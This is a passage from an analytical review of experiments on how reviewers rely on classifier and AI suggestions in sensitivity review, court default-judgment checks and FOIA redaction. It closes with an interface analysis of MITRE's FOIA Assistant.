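In the perfect batch every override was an error by the study's standard, so the number of wrong overrides follows directly from the participants' rates. They missed 15% of the five sensitive documents and wrongly marked 22.5% of the other 15:

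0.15 × 5 + 0.225 × 15 ≈ 4.1 of 20

Each reviewer overrode between one and nine correct predictions. Of the 33 overrides, 27 marked a document sensitive when neither the expert nor the classifier had done so, and six cleared a document that the classifier had correctly flagged. These overrides show under-reliance on the classifier, and most would have led to over-redaction.

Disagreeing with the predictions is not necessarily bad judgment. In earlier work, the Glasgow group had pairs of expert reviewers label 150 documents independently and found a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55. Pooling all eight participants' decisions in the perfect batch, where the predictions matched the expert labels, gives a kappa of about 0.53 with those labels. So participants who could see the expert's answer agreed with it about as much as another expert might have without seeing it. The documents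 were different and the comparison is rough, but it makes it unlikely that participants simply accepted whatever the classifier predicted.

The suggestions surely still had some influence. Every participant found more sensitive documents with the perfect classifier than without suggestions, and one went from finding none of the five to finding three.

### The effect of a confidence score

The confidence scores ranged from 0 to 1. Each batch with suggestions had seven low scores (below 0.35), six medium scores and seven high scores (above 0.7). The researchers assigned the scores at random and then checked that they looked credible for the documents.

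Participants agreed with the classifier more when it displayed higher confidence. At high confidence, six of the eight had a kappa with the classifier above 0.5, compared with one at medium confidence and two at low. Agreement differed significantly across the three levels overall (p = 0.015), but not between any two levels after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The difference between low and high came closest to significance (p = 0.095).

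These results are compatible. The overall test is used to check whether all three averages could plausibly be equal, and it uses all the data. Each pairwise test uses only part of the data and must meet a stricter standard, so with eight people it can easily miss a real difference. Displayed confidence probably affected agreement, but the experiment was too small to show how much or between which levels.

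If people did respond to the score, that is a little worrying, because it was almost no help in judging whether the suggestion was right. A real tool's score could be more useful, since most of the misses in the litigation test by Keeling and colleagues were among documents the tool had classed as borderline. An agency should check that its own tool's errors occur mostly at low confidence before showing anyone the score.

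The scores had no significant effect on speed or balanced accuracy. Participants were slightly slower when confidence was high. McDonald and colleagues suggest that participants took extra care to avoid relying on the classifier alone, which is possible, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

### What it costs to disagree

The 2020 paper gives average speeds for each combination of decision and suggestion, in words a minute:

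| Participant's decision | No suggestion shown | Agrees with suggestion | Disagrees with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 120 | 165 | 116 |
| Not sensitive | 224 | 288 | 188 |

Reviewers were 16% slower when clearing a flagged document than when clearing a document without a suggestion. They were 3.4% slower when marking an unflagged document sensitive than when doing so unaided. Neither slowdown was statistically significant, and the 16% depends heavily on one participant, whose speed fell from 367 words a minute to 72. Without that person, the average speed does not fall, although four of the other seven participants were still slower.

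In this experiment, reviewers took longer to confirm a flag than to overrule it, because confirming meant finding and highlighting the sensitive text. On a 500-word document, confirming would take about 3 minutes and overruling about 2 minutes 40 seconds. Overruling a flag was still slower than clearing an ordinary document. These speeds suggest that time pressure does not lead reviewers to let flags stand, and so does not favour withholding.

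The difference is much larger for unflagged documents. Agreeing that one is not sensitive would take about 1 minute 45 seconds, and marking it sensitive more than 4 minutes. All eight participants were slower when they marked an unflagged document sensitive than when they let one through. A hurried reviewer using this interface would therefore save the most time by leaving unflagged documents alone, which is exactly how missed exemptions get released. (Some of the difference presumably arises because documents that seem sensitive need more thought, with or without a classifier.)

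A tool that drafts the redactions, such as the one the US health department was testing in 2026, could create a different incentive. Accepting text the tool has already highlighted might take one click, while removing the highlighting means working out why it is wrong and perhaps defending that decision later. Time pressure could then favour withholding where the tool has marked text, and still favour release where it has not. The Glasgow participants worked without a deadline and took breaks when they liked, so nobody has yet tested either prediction on this task.

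### Different documents in each condition

The experiment's most serious weakness is that each condition had its own documents. All eight participants judged the same 60, and the same 20 always appeared without suggestions. The researchers varied the order in which people took the batches, which helps control for the effects of practice and tiredness but not for differences between the documents. If the unaided batch happened to contain five unusually obscure sensitive documents, part of the apparent benefit of suggestions would come from the documents shown with them being easier. The usual remedy is to show each document with a suggestion to some people and without one to others.

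The unaided batch may have been unusual. Participants' balanced accuracy on it was 0.50, so McDonald and colleagues describe their judgments as effectively random. But the participants agreed with each other moderately well (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.41). People who were guessing would not agree that much, so the participants seem to have shared an idea of what was sensitive that did not match the labels. Maybe the training had left something out, the documents were misleading, or some of the labels were wrong. In any of these cases, 0.50 may be a poor estimate of how such people would do on other files, and the measured gain from suggestions may be too large.

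The samples are also very small. With five sensitive documents in a batch, a single decision changes a participant's recall by 20 percentage points. The significance tests account for variation between the eight participants but not between the 60 documents, so even a very low p-value doesn't rule out the possibility that a different set of documents would have given different results.

Relying on one expert per document is another problem. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that several would have been better, but they expect the comparison between conditions to remain valid, citing research on search engines in which changing the assessor left the ranking of systems largely unchanged. The analogy is limited because the expert labels in this experiment were both the source of the suggestions and the standard for scoring reviewers. Reviewers who moved towards the perfect classifier's suggestions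 would automatically score better, even on a document the expert had mislabelled.

How much this matters depends on the material. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested people on redacting personal information in a wide range of documents. Its 85 participants agreed with the target labels on 89.4% of the redactions the benchmark classes as mandatory, but on only 47.7% of those it classes as context-dependent. Agreement on Section 27 judgments is surely closer to the second figure, so an "error" on such a document could easily be a defensible reading of the law.

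The classifier's mistakes were artificial too. The researchers changed expert labels at random and then chose the changes that looked like believable errors. A real classifier tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of document, such as those whose sensitivity depends on who wrote to whom. With five scattered errors, the experiment cannot show whether reviewers would learn to watch for a repeated mistake or make the same mistake themselves.

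Finally, the participants were not professionals. McDonald and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, and suggest that governments could hire cheaper, less experienced reviewers, give them suggestions and leave the high-risk documents to experts. That seems premature, because these participants still missed 17 of 40 sensitive documents with the imperfect classifier, and an office would have to know in advance which documents were high-risk.

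### What later studies add

Baron and colleagues cited the Glasgow experiment in their work on the Clinton files and said they would like to run a similar one with US freedom-of-information reviewers. They think that how much a classifier helps real reviewers matters more than how well it scores on its own. No study published by late 2026 appears to have run such an experiment with US reviewers, or to have repeated the Glasgow experiment with the documents rotated between conditions.

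The Glasgow group went on to study how best to group and order documents. *The Role of Latent Semantic Categories and Clustering* (Narvala, McDonald and Ounis, 2022) examines whether grouping documents by subject makes review more efficient. Narvala's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Latent Relationship Information in Documents for Efficient and Effective Sensitivity Review* (2024), describes two experiments on this question. In both, crowd workers looked for personal information in short passages from government documents, without seeing suggestions about individual passages.

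In one experiment, 42 people each reviewed 20 passages in random order and 20 grouped by subject. Narvala swapped the two sets of passages between conditions, which avoids the main flaw of the earlier design. Grouping made people 9% to 16% faster, depending on the grouping method, and did not significantly change accuracy. The gain is modest but more trustworthy than the 72%, and grouping does not give reviewers a suggested answer to rely on.

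Even without grouping, these crowd workers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 to 0.82, far above the 0.50 of the earlier participants. Their task was easier because the passages averaged 73 words and only personal information counted. Narvala also excluded people who got fewer than half of their judgments right. Still, these results are another reason not to treat 0.50 as normal for an unaided reviewer.

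The other experiment used a classifier behind the scenes to put passages that were probably not sensitive first. Twelve people reviewed passages in plain ranked order, 12 in ranked subject groups, and 12 in smaller groups based on both subject and author. Reviewers selected about 37 passages an hour for release with the smaller groups, compared with 27 in plain ranked order. Those counts include any sensitive passages selected by mistake, so a higher count does not by itself show better review. Balanced accuracy was 0.85 with the smaller groups and 0.78 in plain ranked order, but the difference was not significant. The thesis also reports that reviewers were faster and more accurate when linked documents were presented together and when documents were matched to their interests.

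Other recent studies are related but do not test the same thing. *LLM-Assisted Detecting and Redacting Confidential Information for Government Information Disclosure* (2025) compares a language model's redactions of sample Japanese administrative documents with those of experienced testers, but does not describe testers using the model. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a larger experiment, gave 66 law students an AI assistant for a different legal task.

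The closest later study comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested trained staff whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information, and reported the effect of wrong suggestions separately.

In the first of two experiments, 14 people judged 24 one-paragraph excerpts, 16 of them classified. Each person saw half the excerpts with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Stites and colleagues rotated the excerpts so that different people saw the same text in different conditions. People were better at telling classified from unclassified text with correct suggestions than with none, and worse with wrong suggestions. So even trained reviewers over-relied on the suggestions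 to some extent, although each saw only six wrong ones.

The harm was clearest when a machine-learning tool wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and displayed the terms behind its decision. Accuracy on those excerpts was 25% lower than without a suggestion. Accuracy did not drop significantly when a rule-based tool made the same mistake without an explanation. Stites and colleagues conclude that the extra information made the wrong answer more persuasive. That may be so, but the tools also differed in other ways, and finding a significant drop with only one of them does not show that their effects differed.

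*The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) called for research into whether explanations help sensitivity reviewers and which kinds are most useful. The result bears on that question. An agency should not assume that adding reasons to its tool's suggestions will help reviewers spot the wrong ones.

The effects on review time were partly similar to those in Glasgow. The Sandia staff took significantly longer to clear an unclassified excerpt when a tool had wrongly flagged it than when there was no suggestion. This is firmer evidence that rejecting a flag takes extra time. Correct suggestions saved no time on these short texts.

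Sandia's second experiment used full documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive guide to the classification rules, but only seven people took part. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy compared with no suggestion and cut the time by 42%. The effect of wrong suggestions was unclear, with estimates ranging from a large loss of accuracy to a large gain. Participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. If that holds in freedom-of-information work, an office that sends documents for a second review only when reviewers say they are unsure will miss many of the errors caused by over-reliance on suggestions.

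## Controlled experiments on other legal and official document tasks

The Glasgow experiment did not establish what reviewers do when a suggestion is wrong. Researchers studying related tasks have examined this more directly. They found that people who see AI suggestions usually make fewer mistakes overall, but also accept many of the wrong suggestions.

### Law students checking default judgments

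If a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, a court can grant a default judgment, ruling for the company without hearing the other side. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% should have been for a smaller sum, and 32% needed amendment before being granted.

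The team, based mainly at Stanford, built a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out quotes and tables from the case file that seem relevant. The software looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a suggestion, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation citing the remaining quotes. The user can click through to the page, where the cited passage is usually highlighted.

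Sixty-six law students did the task after 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with one of the court's attorneys. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. Both groups used the same website and the same checklist of seven requirements, but only one group saw the suggestions. Each student had up to 12 cases, averaging about 55 pages, and ten minutes for each. Other law students had labelled the cases beforehand, with three labelling each case, and the majority answer counted as correct.

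Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and worked 25.9% faster. The May 2026 version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, gives 5.6% for accuracy. The later version leaves out a few cases, some of which had too few labels. The counts below come from the published accuracy, precision and recall for each requirement, over 1,428 judgments in each group.

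| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments correct | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Defects missed (of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements rejected (of 1,339) | 144 | 76 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. This is plausible because a student who cannot find the sworn statement supporting a date will mark the requirement "Not Satisfied" even if the statement is on page 40, and a quote from that page corrects the mistake. The assistant helped less with missed defects. Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students found concerned the requirement that the company not ask for more in its default request than in its original complaint. On the other six requirements combined, students found 58 of 71 defects with the assistant and 56 without it.

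The significance tests compare 204 pairs of case reviews and do not seem to account for each student reviewing several cases, so the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty of the result slightly. The gain is still sizeable, and the setting was fairly realistic.

### What the students did when the assistant was wrong

The errors in Worledge and colleagues' experiment were the assistant's own, not planted by the researchers. By the published rates, it was wrong on about 104 of the 1,428 judgments. Worledge and colleagues report that the assisted students caught most of these mistakes, but that unaided students tended to get slightly more of the same requirements right in the same cases. So some assisted students were accepting wrong suggestions on questions they would probably have answered correctly alone. The effect was small on each requirement but appeared across requirements.

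Assisted students made about 90 errors in total. If they caught at least 53 of the 104 wrong suggestions, they let at most 51 through, so roughly 39 or more errors must have come from overriding correct suggestions. That would be at least 3% of the correct suggestions. If they caught more of the wrong suggestions, they must have overridden more of the correct ones too. Some students would then resemble the overconfident reviewer imagined earlier, who spots the tool's errors but introduces new ones.

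It also means the students added little to the tool's overall accuracy. Accepting every suggestion unread would have given about 92.7% accuracy, one point less than the assisted students, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant. On the requirement comparing the request with the complaint, the tool alone did slightly better than the students using it. The improvement over unaided students therefore came mostly from the tool, though a court might still want the students' review because someone has to be answerable for the judgment.

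Some of this carries over to exemption review, where a reader with legal training also applies a statute to a long file under time pressure. But most of the court's requirements are factual, and a single quote can often settle them. No quote can show that a page contains nothing exempt, so a redaction tool can't offer comparable evidence for the text it leaves unmarked. When the students had to reason more, to trace who had owned a debt since the original lender wrote it off, the gain was not significant and both groups found only three of the six defects.

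Unaided students rejected eight of the 11 cases with the most serious defects. In one of the audit's samples, the court had rejected none of the 92 requests, although six had such defects. The students had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist itself may have improved accuracy. An agency could try a checklist for exemptions without buying software.

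A four-hour session is too short to show whether months of use make people more careless or better at spotting patterns in the tool's output. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, and Stanford University (2026) announced in August that the team was piloting and evaluating the assistant.

### Trained staff and planted errors

The Sandia experiments are closer to exemption review in one respect, because trained staff read text for information that must not be released. In the first experiment, staff did worse with wrong suggestions than with no suggestions. Knowing how Stites and colleagues made the suggestions helps in interpreting this result.

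For a classified excerpt, the researchers changed the machine-learning tool's label to "unclassified" and lowered its displayed score, but kept the list of key terms and the highlighting that went with the correct label. Accuracy fell by 25%, even though the words that should have made a reader suspicious were still marked on the screen. Perhaps people assumed that the label already took those words into account and that they were harmless. If so, highlighting the relevant evidence offers little protection when the label beside it is wrong.

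The figure rests on only about 28 decisions, since each of the 14 participants saw about two excerpts of this kind, judging by the number of conditions. Stites and colleagues had told participants that the final decision was theirs, whatever the tool suggested. Agencies give a similar assurance about human approval, but in this experiment it was not enough to prevent over-reliance.

In the second experiment, the wrong suggestions were real mistakes made by an existing tool. This made the experiment more realistic but the results harder to analyse, because the documents the tool got wrong may also be harder for people, and the researchers could not show the same document with a correct suggestion to another participant.

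Stites and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment copied the staff's normal work. Staff who are unsure can normally consult a colleague or go back to the classification guide before deciding. The task also differs from much freedom-of-information work because the guide sets out what is classified, whereas Exemption 5 leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment.

### Passages from the source or an explanation from an AI

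The Stanford researchers compared an assistant that quotes its evidence with no assistant. No group saw the suggestions without the quotes, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the quotes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence instead.

The researchers recruited 162 people online and gave each 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three short articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited some so that their style would not give them away. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

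Participants had to click a button to see this evidence. Irons and colleagues wanted to compare the kinds of evidence among people who used them, so they excluded articles on which a participant had hardly opened the evidence, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The experiment therefore cannot show how often reviewers choose to look at the evidence. It also had no group without evidence, so the results do not show how much opening it helps.

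Among people who did look, the kind of evidence made a great difference. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept is

(acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

because accepting a right answer raises both acceptance and accuracy, while accepting a wrong one raises acceptance and lowers accuracy.

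| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who read an AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others, a difference that was highly significant in the researchers' own test. The explanation readers made up for this by accepting nearly all the right answers, whereas people who read the paragraphs rejected about one in six. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it.

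The explanations were probably worse than an independent second opinion. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers prompted that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway, though it presumably often justified them as instructed. ChatGPT did much the same when Baron, Rollings and Oard gave it wrong classifications of the Clinton paragraphs. A redaction tool that picks an exemption and then writes a reason for it could easily produce similarly one-sided arguments.

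The form of evidence mattered most for answers that drew on several parts of an article. Accuracy on short facts, such as a location, was similar in all three groups. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. Whether a passage is predecisional often depends on other pages too, so exemption reviewers may also be less accurate with an explanation than with the full document, although this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis. The study otherwise bears little resemblance to exemption review. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, the articles were short, and each wrong answer contradicted a text that anyone could read.

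### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

The highest rates of following wrong advice come from a task that did not involve documents. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

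In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those with access opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. These two percentages have circulated widely, but they apply only to puzzles in this experiment where someone consulted the chatbot.

They also overstate the harm. People without the chatbot answered only 45.8% of the puzzles correctly, so many of those who followed a wrong answer might well have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it. Access to a wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

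In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse both with and without the chatbot, but there was no reliable evidence that they became less selective about its advice. They followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% among people with no time limit. This is mildly reassuring for a freedom-of-information office with a backlog, though the participants were not reading long files and worked under time pressure for only a few minutes.

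In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, along with entries in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These people overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the ordinary condition, and followed slightly more of its right ones. This was the largest improvement in handling wrong advice in any of these experiments, but they still followed well over half of the wrong answers.

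The puzzles are a poor model of exemption review. They are short, and each has one correct answer and wrong answers that people naturally find attractive. Professional reviewers also know their subject far better than these participants knew the puzzles. The experiments are most useful as evidence of how strongly a confident answer can influence people who could have solved the problem themselves, and of what might reduce that influence.

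### How average accuracy can rise while people follow wrong suggestions

These results are compatible because an average depends on how often the tool is right. Let q be the share of right suggestions, g the gain in accuracy when the suggestion is right, and l the loss when it is wrong. Then:

Change in average accuracy = q × g − (1 − q) × l

In the first puzzle experiment, g was about 25 points and l about 14. With half of the chatbot's answers wrong, average accuracy still rose by about 5.5 points, nearly the same as the gain in the court study. That average does not show that people followed four-fifths of the wrong answers they consulted. At those values of g and l, a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time.

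The data-checking experiment makes the point more sharply. Suppose that the three groups had behaved in the same way but with only 7% of the answers wrong, about the Default Assistant's rate. For every 1,000 answers, 70 of them wrong, the results would be roughly these:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 14 | 42 |
| Right answers rejected | 85 | 148 | 18 |
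| Judgments correct | 90% | 84% | 94% |

An agency that chose between tools by reviewers' overall accuracy would pick the AI explanations, even though reviewers caught the fewest errors with them. It would then let through three times as many of the tool's mistakes as with the paragraphs. Whether that is a bad choice depends on what the mistakes are. The agency would probably prefer the 148 unnecessary objections if the mistakes are unmarked medical details, while flags on harmless sentences would lead to over-redaction.

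The experiments differ widely in how often the suggestions were wrong and where the errors came from, and people would not behave exactly the same way at different error rates.

| Study | Participants | Wrong suggestions | Results when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | About 7%, the tool's own errors | Caught most, but slightly fewer than unaided students judged correctly |
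| Stites and colleagues, first experiment | 14 trained staff | A third of those shown, planted | Less accurate than with no suggestion |
| Irons and colleagues | 162 members of the public | About 30%, planted | Caught about 40% to 81%, depending on the evidence |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 359 people | About half, planted | 31.5% correct, compared with 45.8% unaided |

Planting errors gives researchers enough of them to study. If they rotate the material, they can also compare the same item with a right and a wrong suggestion. But planting errors also exposes people to far more of them than a good tool would make. Stites and colleagues cite research on visual search showing that people are more likely to miss rare things. By that reasoning, reviewers might catch a smaller share of a tool's mistakes as the tool improves. The court study is some evidence against this, since it had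 the lowest error rate in the table and its participants caught most of the errors, but its task was also unusually easy to verify. None of these studies varied the error rate while keeping the task the same.

### What people report about their own reliance

An agency that asks its reviewers whether they over-rely on AI may not get accurate answers. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports experiments in which experienced professionals said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with a fuller explanation, but their decisions showed that they had not. They were more accurate with the fuller explanations, so something about the explanations helped.

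People here claimed more reliance than they showed, which is harmless, but other experiments suggest that the opposite can happen. In the data-checking study, people who read AI explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than those with the full article, yet their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the other group. In the first puzzle experiment, people who could use the chatbot were about 12 points more confident than those who could not, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers had been wrong.

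In the third puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were after every answer, and a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. An office could therefore use reviewers' confidence to help decide which decisions to look at first, but not to measure how many wrong suggestions reviewers are accepting. A survey in which reviewers say they check everything carefully would be even weaker evidence of how many they accept.

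Irons and colleagues asked people separately how much they trusted the evidence and how much they trusted the AI that produced the answers. People trusted the AI explanations no more than the articles or paragraphs, but after reading the explanations they trusted the original answers considerably more. A reviewer could honestly report doubting a tool's stated reasons and still be more inclined to accept its redactions because of them.

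### Features that may help reviewers catch wrong suggestions

Quoted evidence is the best-supported feature that an agency could ask a supplier for. People who saw paragraphs from the source caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who saw an AI's explanation, and the court assistant, which relied on verified quotes, improved both speed and accuracy. Worledge and colleagues review earlier research that also found that explanations of how a model reached its answer can increase over-reliance, while evidence that lets people verify the answer can reduce it. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

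I would expect less from quotes in exemption review than in court.

The quotes there came with tests of fact, but a tool can always quote a sentence that looks deliberative as convincing support for flagging it. If a tool flags the Dunmore sentence in the email to the landlord's agent, quoting that sentence only makes the wrong flag look more convincing. Quoting the address line would help. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study in which one of eight participants remarked that evidence felt more trustworthy when it contained the same keywords as the question and answer. That reaction is understandable, but it could lead a reviewer to accept the Dunmore flag.

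The layout of the evidence can also make checking harder. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into claims, each on a card with its supporting evidence. The designers wanted people to be able to verify answers flexibly, but the rigid cards constrained how participants did so. Reviewers probably need an easy way to get from the quote to the whole document, which the court assistant provides.

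These studies offer little direct support for making reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion. The court, Sandia and data-checking experiments all showed people the AI's answer from the start, and the puzzle experiments let them consult the chatbot whenever they liked. The argument for deciding first is that reviewers would have their own view to compare with the suggestion. It would also create a record of who changed a right decision to a wrong one, which the averages above don't show. But reviews would take longer. The law students were faster largely because they could check a quote instead of searching 55 pages, and they would lose most of that saving if they had to search first.

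The evidence for requiring a written reason is equally thin. The Glasgow participants had to comment on every decision, both with and without suggestions, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the comments. The law students in both groups had to answer each part of the checklist, which raises the same problem. Having to write a reason might prompt reviewers to look at the text again. If the tool drafts the reason and the reviewer only has to leave it in place, it would be closer to the AI explanations that made people worse at catching errors.

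Letting people choose how much explanation they see may be worth trying. Hood found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they had this choice, whichever level they picked, and that they disliked the AI less. The feature is easy to build, but the evidence for it comes from one set of experiments outside freedom-of-information work.

Payment and immediate feedback have stronger experimental support, since together they doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test them separately, so either one might account for most of the effect. Feedback seems more natural than payment for a government office, but it is also harder to provide. The experimenters could give it immediately because they already knew the answers to the puzzles, whereas a reviewer who wrongly approves a redaction may never learn of the mistake.

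## Design studies with freedom-of-information analysts

Hardly any of the evidence so far comes from people who answer freedom-of-information requests for a living. Three such analysts helped MITRE design its highlighting tool, the FOIA Assistant, and Branting and colleagues describe what the analysts asked for and what MITRE built. Their account gives a good idea of how experienced analysts think about redaction, but it does not include a test of whether analysts redact better with the tool.

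### What the analysts asked for

The three analysts came from one US federal agency and had 29 years' experience between them. In individual interviews, each went through an unredacted record that the agency had already processed, explaining the reason for each redaction while the interviewer pressed for more detail. This method, which psychologists call cognitive task analysis, can bring out habits that experts would forget to mention if they were just asked to describe their job.

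The analysts' decisions depended on the type of record, who had requested it and whether it concerned an open investigation, none of which the text of a passage shows. For example, an agency would withhold a home address from a journalist, but the person who lives there already knows it. Releasing an ordinary-looking date could do harm while an investigation is still open. The analysts also had detailed rules for personal information. They included titles in their redactions, did not treat every address as personal, and left the domain visible when they redacted a personal email address. Branting and colleagues caution that analysts at another agency might have different rules.

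The tool receives little of this context. The program on the analyst's computer sends the server only the text of each document, so a suggestion cannot depend on who requested the records or, unless the document mentions it, on whether an investigation is open. Analysts have to remember these facts themselves, because the published interface does not appear to show them beside the highlights.

In the first workshop, the analysts ranked possible features by usefulness. They did not welcome features that seemed intended to automate their professional judgment, and preferred ones that would make them more aware of sensitive information and help them exercise that judgment. This probably helps explain why the tool redacts nothing until someone accepts a suggestion. But what people say in a workshop may not predict how they behave at work. An analyst who dislikes automation in principle might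 still accept highlights without much thought late in a long, overdue request, and one who distrusts the tool might reject many correct suggestions.

The analysts then sketched rough screens together. In later workshops they did card sorts, in which they put examples into categories. For Exemption 5, the categories were "likely exempt", "likely not exempt" and a middle one for statements that needed more information. For Exemption 6, two analysts ranked types of personal information by how unique each is to one person and how easily someone could retrieve it. They could also add types that the researchers had not listed, such as biometric data and driving licences.

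The interface left out the middle category. The tool either highlights a sentence as deliberative or leaves it unmarked, so a clearly exempt sentence looks the same as one that is exempt only if the decision was still open. A second colour could have shown the difference, though the classifier would have needed a way to detect it.

### The interface as a reviewer meets it

The left panel lists each document in a request with its number of pages, suggestions and accepted redactions. The middle panel shows the document. Red highlights mark personal information, blue ones mark deliberative language, and green ones mark dollar amounts, which may be confidential business information under Exemption 4.

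The analyst can accept the current suggestion by pressing the spacebar, or right-click any highlight to accept or reject it. A panel on the right lists the suggestions, each with a checkbox to accept it and an X to reject it. The analyst can sort this list alphabetically, filter it by exemption or search it for a word. A "Redact All" button then accepts every suggestion still on the list.

If the tool misses something, the analyst draws a box around the text and chooses an exemption. Analysts will often need to do the same for exemptions the software does not cover. MITRE's 2023 factsheet, *Freedom of Information Act Assistant*, reports that the three exemptions the tool focuses on account for more than 37% of all redactions. Even that figure overstates its coverage, because for Exemption 4 the tool detects only dollar amounts, in a module built for demonstration. Exemption 7(C) is less of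 a gap because text that falls under it almost always falls under Exemption 6 too, so the tool can flag the text and the analyst can add the second exemption.

When the analyst clicks "Release", the program produces a redacted PDF. The analyst can also withhold the whole file.

### The effort of agreeing, disagreeing and adding

The counts below are estimates based on the published description of the interface. Nobody has reported timing analysts on these steps, and the conclusions about likely errors come from analysis rather than measurement.

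| What the analyst wants to do | Quickest way | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a suggestion | Press the spacebar or tick the box | 1 |
| Reject a suggestion | Click the X | 1 |
| Leave a suggestion undecided | Do nothing, and the text stays in | 0 |
| Accept a whole group | Filter or search, then click "Redact All" | About 2, however large the group |
| Add a missed passage | Pick the drawing tool, draw a box, choose an exemption | About 3 |
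| Redact only part of a highlight | Reject it, then draw a smaller box | About 4 |

Accepting and rejecting an AI suggestion take the same effort with a mouse. Analysts using the keyboard can accept with the spacebar, but there is apparently no shortcut for rejecting, so they have to reach for the mouse. Anyone who gets into a rhythm of pressing the spacebar will tend to over-redact. Adding a shortcut for rejecting would be an easy fix.

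If the analyst does not act on a suggestion, the flagged text stays in the released file. This favours openness because the software cannot withhold anything on its own, but an analyst who skips a page may release text that the tool had correctly flagged. Branting and colleagues do not describe any warning for an analyst who clicks "Release" with suggestions still undecided.

Partly correct suggestions may cause the most over-redaction. Suppose the official in the invented Dunmore email had written, "Since the lease runs out in March, I think we should close the Dunmore office." The classifier works on whole sentences, so it would highlight all or none of this one. The agency may well have to release the fact about the lease, but withholding the whole sentence takes one keystroke, while keeping the lease date visible takes about four actions. The mistake is also easy to overlook because most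 of the suggestion is right.

Drawing a box around a missed passage takes only a few seconds, but finding it in the unmarked text takes more work. Scanned pages make the search harder because the published version of the tool could read text stored in a PDF but not text that existed only as an image. A scanned page without stored text would therefore have no highlights, just like a page that the tool had read but found nothing to flag in.

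The invented request used earlier to estimate errors shows how much effort an analyst could save by not checking. A perfect reviewer who dealt with every flag and every miss individually would need about 4,160 actions, over a quarter of them to add the 375 missed sentences, and would also have to read the whole request. An analyst who clicked "Redact All" on each document without filtering would finish in minutes but leave all of the tool's errors in place.

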